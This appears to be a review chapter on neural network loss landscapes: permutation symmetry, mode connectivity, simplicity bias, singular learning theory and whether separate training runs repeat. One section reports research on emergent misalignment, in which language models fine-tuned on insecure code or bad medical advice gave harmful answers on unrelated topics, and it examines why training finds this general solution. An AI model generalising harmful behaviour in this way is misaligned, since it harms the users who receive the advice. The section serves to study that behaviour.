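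Baturin's preprint bounds the barrier between near-optimal settings of a network with one hidden layer, limits on the incoming weights and a penalty on the outgoing ones. The barrier shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n+1)), where m is the number of hidden units and n is the number of inputs (at least 2). Halving this bound takes 8 times as many units with 2 inputs but 2,048 times as many with 10. In Baturin's main experiment, the barrier was at most 0.000017 for all 720 pairs of networks with 16 or more hidden units, so the bound is probably far from tight. The proof uses idle units as temporary substitutes, as in the XOR example.

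### Many arrangements of the same network

The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Suppose a network computes

f(v) = W₂ η(W₁v),

where v is the input, W₁ and W₂ hold the incoming and outgoing weights of the hidden units, and η acts on each unit separately. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching columns of W₂ makes two units change places without affecting the output. A hidden layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and two such layers have about 13 trillion.

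*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual random starting weights make all these arrangements equally likely, and that gradient descent treats them all alike. Two runs that learn the same ten distinct features therefore have a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of putting them in the same order. This means that training can produce the same function every time, a repeatability of 1, even though the weights almost never repeat.

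Permutation symmetry can also create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. A network with two hidden units can calculate the absolute value of v as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the units makes the incoming weights −1 and 1. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives incoming weights of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's units back before averaging removes the barrier.

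Other symmetries are continuous. A ReLU network computes the same function if one unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve. The move from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) is also a rescaling, which multiplies the first weight by a quarter and the second by four. Continuous symmetries produce connected curves of weight settings that compute the same function, whereas reordering units produces separate copies.

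### Straight lines after alignment

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutation symmetry accounts for the loss barriers between separately trained networks if the networks are wide enough. Some reordering of one network's units should usually remove nearly all of the barrier on the straight line to another. Most trained networks would then lie in the same basin, apart from the order of their units.

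Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with a set of methods called Git Re-Basin. Activation matching pairs units across two networks that respond similarly to the same inputs. Weight matching instead pairs units one-to-one to maximize the total similarity of their weights. Reordering one layer also rearranges the weights of the next, so weight matching revisits each layer repeatedly.

These methods worked only on wide networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) report in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that reordering reduced the barrier enough on CIFAR-10 only when ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width or VGG-16 was four times its normal width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give a range of 16 to 32 times for Git Re-Basin. In their own ResNet-20 experiments, large barriers remained after reordering at the normal width and at twice that width. The usual explanation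 for the need for width was the larger number of possible pairings in a wider layer.

Imperfect matching also weakens the signals inside an averaged network. If two paired units have uncorrelated outputs, each with a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5. Jordan and colleagues found that this loss of variance can remain after alignment and corrected it by rescaling the units. Their correction extended the results to networks with other kinds of internal normalisation, or none.

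### Transformers and wider symmetries

Reordering units left substantial barriers between transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) reduced these barriers by using more of transformers' symmetries.

Permutations reorder the units of a layer. Semi-permutations can also split a unit into weaker copies, since ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z). Attention heads in transformers, which combine information from different positions in the input, can be split in the same way. Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the vector that passes from layer to layer. They leave the function unchanged if the adjoining weights change to match, because the normalisation step depends on the vector's length and not on its direction. The widest class is all invertible linear transformations.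 Inside an attention head, some weight matrices affect the result only through their product, so one can change if another changes to compensate. The two-weight network has the same symmetry, with single numbers in place of matrices.

Theus and colleagues began with weight matching, then adjusted the alignment by training. At each step, they mixed the two networks in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, measured the mixture's loss and changed the alignment to lower that loss. They used small vision transformers, which classify images, and a smaller version of the language model GPT-2.

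| Alignment | Barrier, vision transformer on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, vision transformer on CIFAR-100 | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with permutations in place of rotations | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The pairings of units and attention heads hardly changed during this extra training, so nearly all the improvement over weight matching came from small corrections to the rotation. For GPT-2, a barrier of 0.41 remained. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of that size means the typical probability given to the correct next token (a word or part of one) falls by about a third. Both kinds of model had only six layers, so the experiments don't show whether the largest current models have similar straight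 paths between separate runs.

### Width without alignment

Ito and colleagues found that there can be almost no barrier between very wide networks, even without reordering their units. They averaged pairs of separately trained networks with 16 or 32 times the normal width. The averaged networks were 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, depending on the network and data. Weight matching reduced this loss in one of the four tests and increased it in the other three, although each test used only three pairs. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also did little harm.

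The explanation is that one wide network can contain two others side by side. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units and multiply their input by x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. In the first, x₁ and y₁ are 1 and the other weights are 0. In the second, x₂ and y₂ are 1 and the others are 0. Their average has all four weights at 0.5, so its output is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 times the input, a quarter of the sum of the two networks' outputs. The average works like an ensemble, combining both networks' predictions but with a weaker signal.

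Shrinking all of a classifier's outputs by the same factor doesn't change which class scores highest, but it makes the predictions less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs, using a fifth of the test images to choose the scale. With this correction, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.09.

Besides being wide, the two networks had to use largely separate units, and each network's weights had to respond little to signals from the other. Strong weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, encouraged these last two conditions. When the team made it 30 times weaker, large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The team used mostly simple image data because the effect requires such wide networks.

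### Units with fixed roles

Another way to avoid alignment is to make each unit take the same role in every run, a property that Bürgin and colleagues call neuron identifiability. A designer can try to achieve this by fixing some of a unit's weights in advance or removing some of its connections. The units are then no longer formally interchangeable, but this may make no difference on the data.

Suppose that unit A receives only the first pixel of an image, unit B receives only the second, and the two pixels are always equally bright. Either unit can then detect the same features with the same weights, so which unit learns which feature can still differ between runs. If the second pixel is always a tenth as bright as the first, unit B can still detect the same feature as unit A but needs a weight ten times as large. With weight decay, training therefore favours unit A for detecting that feature.

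Bürgin and colleagues define the realisation cost of a function for a given unit as the size of the smallest weights with which the unit can compute it. If every reassignment of functions among units would raise the total cost substantially, separate training runs should tend to give each unit the same function. Reducing symmetry in this way could make the weights more repeatable, whereas alignment only compares runs after they have finished. The argument assumes that training favours small weights, and its exact form applies to inputs that vary in relatively few directions.

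### Whether connected minima give the same outcome

Two networks can be connected by a straight line of constant loss and still compute different functions. Consider a network with inputs a and b, weights p and q, and output pa + qb. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target output of 1, so the loss is (p + q − 1)². The minima form the straight line p + q = 1, and the barrier between any two of them is zero. But for the new input a = 1, b = 0, the network outputs 1 at the minimum (p, q) = (1, 0) and 0 at the minimum (p, q) = (0, 1).

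Gradient descent changes p and q by the same amount here, so p − q stays constant. A run from (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0), and a run from (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). If each start is equally likely, the repeatability is 1 for the loss and 0.5 for the function. The flat path between the two minima doesn't affect either figure, because training stops when it reaches that path.

Larger networks have similar conserved quantities. In the network with two hidden units, gradient flow conserves x₁² − y₁² and x₂² − y₂². The zero-loss path in the table above changes both quantities, so gradient flow generally cannot follow it. Baturin reports that Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino found that such conservation laws can divide the weight space of ReLU networks with one hidden layer into disconnected parts. Gradient flow that starts in one part then cannot reach minima in another, even if a low-loss path leads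 to them.

Connected networks also make different predictions. Two separately trained ResNet-164 networks, like those Garipov and colleagues joined by a curve, classified 20% of CIFAR-100 test images differently. In Draxler and colleagues' experiments, the sets of images that two deep networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Predictions also change along a curve. When Garipov and colleagues combined the network at one end with a network 40% of the way along, the pair was as accurate as a combination of the two ends. If the path contained only rewritten versions of one network, combining them would not improve accuracy.

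Alignment doesn't remove these differences, since it rearranges a network's weights without changing what the network computes. For aligned ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the normal width, Kiss and colleagues found that combining the predictions of two networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.0% to 95.8%, which would not have happened if both networks computed the same function.

Kiss and colleagues also found that accuracy peaks slightly just inside each end of the straight line between two aligned networks. A tenth of the way along, it rose by about 0.2 percentage points. The predicted class changed for about 120 of the 10,000 test images, of which about 60 became correct, 40 became wrong, and the rest changed from one wrong class to another. The changed predictions matched the second network's barely more often than they matched those of an unrelated third network, and moving the same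 distance in a random direction did not improve accuracy. They have not yet explained the effect.

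## Volume and simplicity: which functions training finds

Two networks with the same training loss can compute different functions, even when a flat path joins their minima. But if one function takes up far more of weight space than the others, separate training runs may keep finding it, for much the same reason that evolution keeps finding RNA shapes that many sequences fold into.

### The parameter–function map

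The parameter–function map is the rule that assigns an input–output function to each weight setting. A single unit with two weights, p and q, shows how uneven this map can be. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if pa + qb is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is always 0 when both inputs are 0, so functions can differ only on the other three input pairs, which leaves 2³ = 8 conceivable functions. Suppose p and q are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

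| Function | Weights that produce it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On if either input is on | Both positive | 1/4 |
| Always off | Both negative | 1/4 |
| Copies a | p positive, q negative, p larger in size | 1/8 |
| On if a is on and b is off | p positive, q negative, q larger in size | 1/8 |
| Copies b | q positive, p negative, q larger in size | 1/8 |
| On if b is on and a is off | q positive, p negative, p larger in size | 1/8 |
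| On only if both are on | None | 0 |
| On if exactly one is on | None | 0 |

Two random weight settings compute the same function with probability 3/16, compared with 1/8 if all eight functions were equally common.

Training data rule out some of these functions. If the only example is a = 1, b = 0 with a desired output of 1, three functions fit, with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Drawing weights at random until they fit the example would give the first function half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Statisticians call the original probabilities the prior and these rescaled ones the Bayesian posterior.

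Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior for a larger network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one on/off output. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. The team drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

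The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or 1/(88.7r). By this formula, the most common function has a probability of 1.1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolated, because a sample of 10 billion cannot measure probabilities far below one in 10 billion. If the formula holds throughout, two random networks compute the same function about once in 4,800 pairs.

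All the common functions were simple, meaning that their lists of outputs compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with the bound that links a phenotype's probability to its complexity, substituting weights for genotypes and functions for phenotypes. The bias toward simple functions helps a network only if the function it has to learn is also simple. The network made more errors on new inputs when the team trained it on more complex target functions.

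### Gradient training compared with random sampling

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing weights at random. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether the two methods give the same functions with the same probabilities. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. Each run stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They identified the network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They estimated the results of random sampling with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

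The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both gradient training and random sampling. Each function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient training and 1.61% for random sampling.

By these figures, two runs match far more often than they would by chance, but most pairs may still differ. If 50 functions account for 90% of the probability, two runs give identical labels to all 100 images at least 0.9²/50, or 1.6%, of the time. High accuracy also explains some of the concentration, because networks that mislabel only about two images in 100, and tend to mislabel the same difficult ones, have few ways to differ. They would have more ways to differ on a larger test set.

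Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter–function map mainly determines which functions training finds, while the training method has a smaller effect. Changing the optimizer or the batch size shifted the probabilities of finding particular functions. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, did not find functions that made up 34% of the probability under ordinary training.

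### Training without gradients

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes a "guess and check" method that trains networks without gradients, by drawing random weights until a network fits every training example. In tests with very few examples, these networks classified new images about as accurately as networks trained by gradient descent. The paper proposes the volume hypothesis, according to which solutions that work well on new data take up much more of weight space than solutions that do not.

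The slides *Loss landscape is all you need* describe the task, which was to separate two classes of image after seeing 2 to 32 examples, using a network with more than 10,000 weights. That network can fit all its training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so its success on new images was not guaranteed. However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the size of their weights. They note that gradient descent would have done much better without this matching, because guess and check mostly finds solutions with higher losses.

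The choice of starting weights also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified the examples correctly, and training almost stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number leaves a ReLU classifier's decisions unchanged.

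In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the training method. Adding layers worsened the results of both methods, so the harm from depth came from the architecture.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) agrees that random networks can work well on new data but argues that the loss landscape is the wrong explanation. Its experiments reproduced the result of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to lack the usual bias towards simple functions. On this account, the parameter–function map makes good solutions common, and the loss only rules out functions that do not fit the training data.

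### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The later evidence is mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies guess and check in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network. It proves that the solutions do worse on new data as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, so neither finding is a general rule.

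*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes experiments by Yang and colleagues in which typical low-loss networks often matched or beat carefully trained ones. Yang and colleagues had used far more training data than Peleg and Hein, so Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explained why the two groups' results disagreed.

Guess and check takes too long with many examples. A rule that labels two classes at random fits 32 examples about once in 4 billion attempts. Pakman and colleagues therefore used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which makes small random changes to the weights and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a change with probability

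min(1, g(old)/g(new)),

where g is the current estimate for each combination. Moves towards combinations that seem common are less likely to go ahead, so the search also reaches rare ones. To keep the calculation manageable, the team allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1. The table gives the results for the smallest of their three networks, which has about 76,000 weights and sorts images into ten classes. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

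| Data | Training examples | Accuracy, random sampling | Accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

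The gap shrank as the data grew, both in these comparisons and in most of their others. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of solutions matters more as data increase. The MNIST result is less clear because, as the last column shows, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 examples but 2.2 times as many with 600. The MNIST gap may have shrunk partly because both accuracies were approaching 100%. Gradient descent still led by 5 to 14 points with the largest training sets, across all three networks and both datasets.

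With more training examples, the networks that fitted them also became more alike in test accuracy. Picking one of these networks at random would therefore give a more repeatable accuracy, although networks with equal accuracy can still make different errors.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner divides its probability between regions of weight space. For each setting w of the weights, the learner multiplies the prior probability by a factor measuring how well w explains the data. This factor is e^(−nL(w)), where n is the number of examples and L(w) is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct answer. The sum of these products over a region is Z, and the region's free energy is F = −log Z, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

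A region can have a low free energy because its best loss is low or because many settings come close to that loss. The learning coefficient, λ, measures the second property. For small ε, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum scales roughly as ε^λ, so it shrinks more slowly as ε decreases if λ is small. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates a related quantity, the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would behave almost exactly like a given trained network.

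For the loss w², the settings within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. The loss (xy − 1)² has two weights, but moving along its curve of minima doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Mathematicians call such a minimum degenerate.

The approximate formula for free energy follows from these volumes. Settings contribute substantially to the total only if their excess loss is no more than about 1/n, because the factor e^(−nL) falls quickly beyond that. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives

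F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is now the region's lowest loss. Suppose region A has L = 0.010 and λ = 10, while region B has L = 0.012 and λ = 5.

| Examples, n | F of region A | F of region B | Region with more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 69 = 79 | 12 + 35 = 47 | B |
| 25,350 | 254 + 101 = 355 | 304 + 51 = 355 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 + 115 = 1,115 | 1,200 + 58 = 1,258 | A |

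With little data, B's larger volume outweighs its slightly higher loss. The odds are e to the power of the difference in F, so at 1,000 examples they favour B by more than 100 trillion to one. With more data, the difference in loss matters more, because nL grows in proportion to n while λ log n grows slowly.

Two independent Bayesian samples would therefore almost always come from the same region, except near the switch. At 25,350 examples, they would do so only half the time. At about 22,800 or 27,900 examples, the odds favor one region by close to 100 to one. The formula omits smaller terms, which could move the switch, and it holds only when n is large.

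### What carries over to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learners. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes training itself as continually minimising free energy, but the theorem alone does not justify that description.

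*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) contrasts gradient descent, which searches locally, with the Bayesian posterior, which concentrates around the most degenerate minimisers of the loss wherever they lie. A training run may never reach a region of low free energy if it starts elsewhere and the route there goes uphill. For example, on the loss (xy − 1)², gradient flow stops at a point that depends on its starting weights, whereas a Bayesian sample can come from anywhere on either branch of the curve xy = 1, where the loss is zero.

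Random batches add noise, which could in principle make a run explore as a Bayesian sampler does. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and stay the same throughout training. In real training, the noise depends on the examples and the current weights, so it generally meets neither condition.

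Some evidence suggests that training and Bayesian learning pass through similar stages. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a tiny network that must represent more features than it has hidden dimensions. In a version with six features and two hidden dimensions, all the known sudden changes during training led to a lower loss and a higher λ. A Bayesian learner also moves to a lower loss and a higher λ as data accumulate, going from regions like B to regions like A. But in training the amount of data is fixed and the number of steps grows, so the free-energy formula does not give the step at which a change will happen. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to stages of gradient training as conjectural.

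Researchers can also measure degeneracy near the weights that a training run has reached. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of λ for this purpose and found signs that it varies with how engineers train a network. Such measurements don't explain why training reached those weights.

### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. For a small change δ, the rise is about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest.

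Optimizers could end up in flat regions partly because those regions are larger. In one dimension, cutting the curvature to a quarter doubles the width of the region below a given loss. In 100 dimensions, the same change in every direction multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, argued that minima that work well on new data have much larger basins of attraction than those that don't, so random starts usually lead to good ones. They also showed that simple solutions have low curvature in two-layer networks.

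Step size gives flat minima another advantage. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If ηh exceeds 2, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20. Noise from random batches also raises the loss more at a sharp minimum, which makes a run more likely to leave it.

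However, sharpness depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the weights can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. For example, the network that multiplies its input by xy computes the same function at every minimum of (xy − 1)², because xy = 1 at each of them, but the largest curvature there is 2(x² + y²), which varies from one minimum to another.

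| Minimum (x, y) | Function | Largest curvature | Highest learning rate at which training can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Output equals input | 4 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | Output equals input | 8.5 | 0.24 |
| (10, 0.1) | Output equals input | 200 | 0.01 |

All three networks give identical outputs on new inputs, so the differences in sharpness cannot explain how well they perform. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at all three, because rescaling multiplies nearby volumes by a constant without changing how fast they shrink. Sharpness can still influence which weights training reaches, because the optimizer takes its steps in the original weights. As the previous section showed, each step of ordinary size shrinks x² − y² slightly, which moves the run towards (1, 1), the flattest point on the curve.

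The biological parallel is survival of the flattest, the advantage that robust genotypes gain when mutations are frequent. Suppose genotype A makes 1.5 times as many copies as genotype B, but 80% of A's mutations are fatal, compared with 30% of B's. If each copy carries U mutations on average, A leaves 1.5e^(−0.8U) viable copies for every e^(−0.3U) from B. A therefore does better at U = 0.5 (1.01 against 0.86) but worse at U = 1.5 (0.45 against 0.64).

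Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with random errors. They took 12 pairs in which one organism copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the other and let each pair compete at various mutation rates. In every pair, the slower organism won once the mutation rate was high enough, because more of its mutated descendants survived. A training run has no population of descendants, so its bias toward flat regions has to come from volume, step size or noise.

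### General and narrow solutions in language models

Engineers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Many functions fit those examples, and training can find a surprising one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before publication had not expected it.

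Turner and colleagues created other narrow datasets, including one of bad medical advice. A model could fit this dataset by giving bad advice on every subject (the general solution) or only on medicine (the narrow solution). In further work that began in 2025, they investigated why training finds the general solution. They obtained the narrow one by penalising changes to the model's behaviour outside medicine, then compared the two.

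The general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a weight change of a given size. It was also more stable, in that randomly disturbing the weights raised its loss less. Both results fit the idea that training favours solutions that need small weight changes and lie in flatter regions.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how efficiency could produce broad behaviour. Its tendency to give bad advice is u + vm, where m is 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Training on medical questions alone pushes this tendency towards 1. The purely general solution is u = 1, v = 0, and the purely narrow one is u = 0, v = 2, which needs a weight twice as large. Gradient descent from zero ends at u = 0.8, v = 0.4, so the tendency is 1 on medical questions and 0.8 on all others.

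The team's measurements do not prove that efficiency and stability cause the outcome. The team compared particular solutions in particular models, and training the narrow solution differently might have produced a more efficient one. The size of a weight change, like sharpness, also depends on how the network is parametrised. This matters less here because both solutions start from the same model and training adjusts the same weights for both.

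Li and colleagues dispute how broadly the general solution applies. They fine-tuned six models on four narrow datasets, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 unrelated prompts. The farther a prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.60) with human scores.

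The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues compared the same material written as advice and as code, the code version produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. In one model, the internal directions that separate misaligned from ordinary behaviour were similar for bad medical and bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated for bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

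These findings are evidence against the idea that every narrow dataset leads to the same general solution. They are still consistent with the explanation based on efficiency and stability, since a broad solution may be more efficient than a narrow one for each dataset even if the broad solution differs between datasets.

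## What repeats between training runs

The size and flatness of a region affect how likely training is to end there, but several regions may be almost equally likely. To see what repeats, researchers train the same network many times and change only the random seed. The trained networks usually reach similar losses, but they can differ in their individual answers, the skills they learn and how they handle unfamiliar inputs.

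### When a run settles into a basin

Two training runs can end with different weights because they start from different weights or see the examples in a different order. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied the second cause alone. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two identical copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of examples and random alterations to the images.

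The team measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two trained copies. If the error stayed less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two copies' errors, they called the network stable at step k. From that step on, the order of the examples no longer affected which basin the run ended in.

| Network | Images | When it became stable | Share of training completed |
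|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | At the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training images, and ImageNet is much larger than the other two collections. For every network except LeNet, copies that separated at the start of training ended with such a high barrier that the worst network on the line between them did no better than guessing.

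A later fork also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for the full length after every fork. The results did not change, so stability came from the state the network had reached by step k.

The times in the table are based on error on test images. When error was measured on training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step the team tried.

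Singh, Adilova and colleagues, in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, compare the two copies to friends who lose each other in fog on the way down a mountain. If they separate near the bottom, they end up a short walk apart, but if they separate near the top, they may come down on opposite sides. Their approximation for the barrier at the midpoint of the line comes to

barrier ≈ hd²/8,

where d is the distance between the finished copies and h is the average curvature of the loss at the two ends, measured along the line. Copies that finish half as far apart have a quarter of the barrier if the curvature is the same. The approximation reproduces the trend in the experiments, though not the exact heights.

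Frankle and colleagues also found that the very sparse networks in their experiments matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable, meaning that repeated training runs reached the same basin. To make a sparse network, they trained a full one, removed its smallest weights, and returned the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step. They then trained the smaller network again. When they returned the weights to step 0, the pruned ResNet-20 was unstable and lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. Full-sized networks reach full accuracy even when they are unstable.

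### One changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a disturbance can send a training run to a different basin. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 at the start of training was enough to produce a large loss barrier between the two trained copies.

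The same small changes had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, a disturbance had to be about 10% as large as the original random weights to produce a barrier. A wider and shallower network, larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate all made training more stable. But even a wide, shallow network with a slow learning-rate increase remained unstable at the start.

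The comparison with the butterfly effect is loose. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially at first, but Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in either the distance between the copies or the barrier.

Reordering the units of one copy did not lower the barriers, which Kwok and colleagues take as a sign that the copies computed different functions. This test is not decisive, because reordering often leaves large barriers between networks of this width. Two other results support their interpretation. Earlier and larger disturbances made the networks' internal responses to images differ more, and pairs that differed more gained more accuracy from combining their predictions.

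### A shared pretrained start

Fine-tuning usually starts from a network pretrained on a large general dataset. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended in the same basin, had similar internal features and made similar mistakes. Classifiers trained on the same task from random weights did none of these things. Pretraining had apparently taken the network past the point where small differences between runs lead to different basins.

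Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more repeatable in the image models that Kwok and colleagues tested, but not always in their language models. They fine-tuned versions of Google's language model BERT with 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers between copies. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some tests of OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suggest that heavily pretrained models may fit their pretraining data too closely and so become easier to disrupt, but they did not test this explanation.

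### Loss, accuracy and individual answers

Pythia is a family of language models with public data and training records. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights. Counting the original, each size had ten runs. Each run used a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text.

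Average accuracy was similar across seeds. On tasks where the models beat guessing, only two of the 50 runs differed in accuracy from others of their size by more than two standard deviations. Both were among the ten runs with 410 million weights, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Their weights began to change in an unusual way long before their accuracy fell, but reliably predicting a run's final accuracy took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

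Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. The team measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. From about step 10,000 to the end, it was around 0.5. If a test has four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

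Agreement between runs reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were still poor at the tasks, then fell as their answers improved. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all gave the same wrong answers at that early stage.

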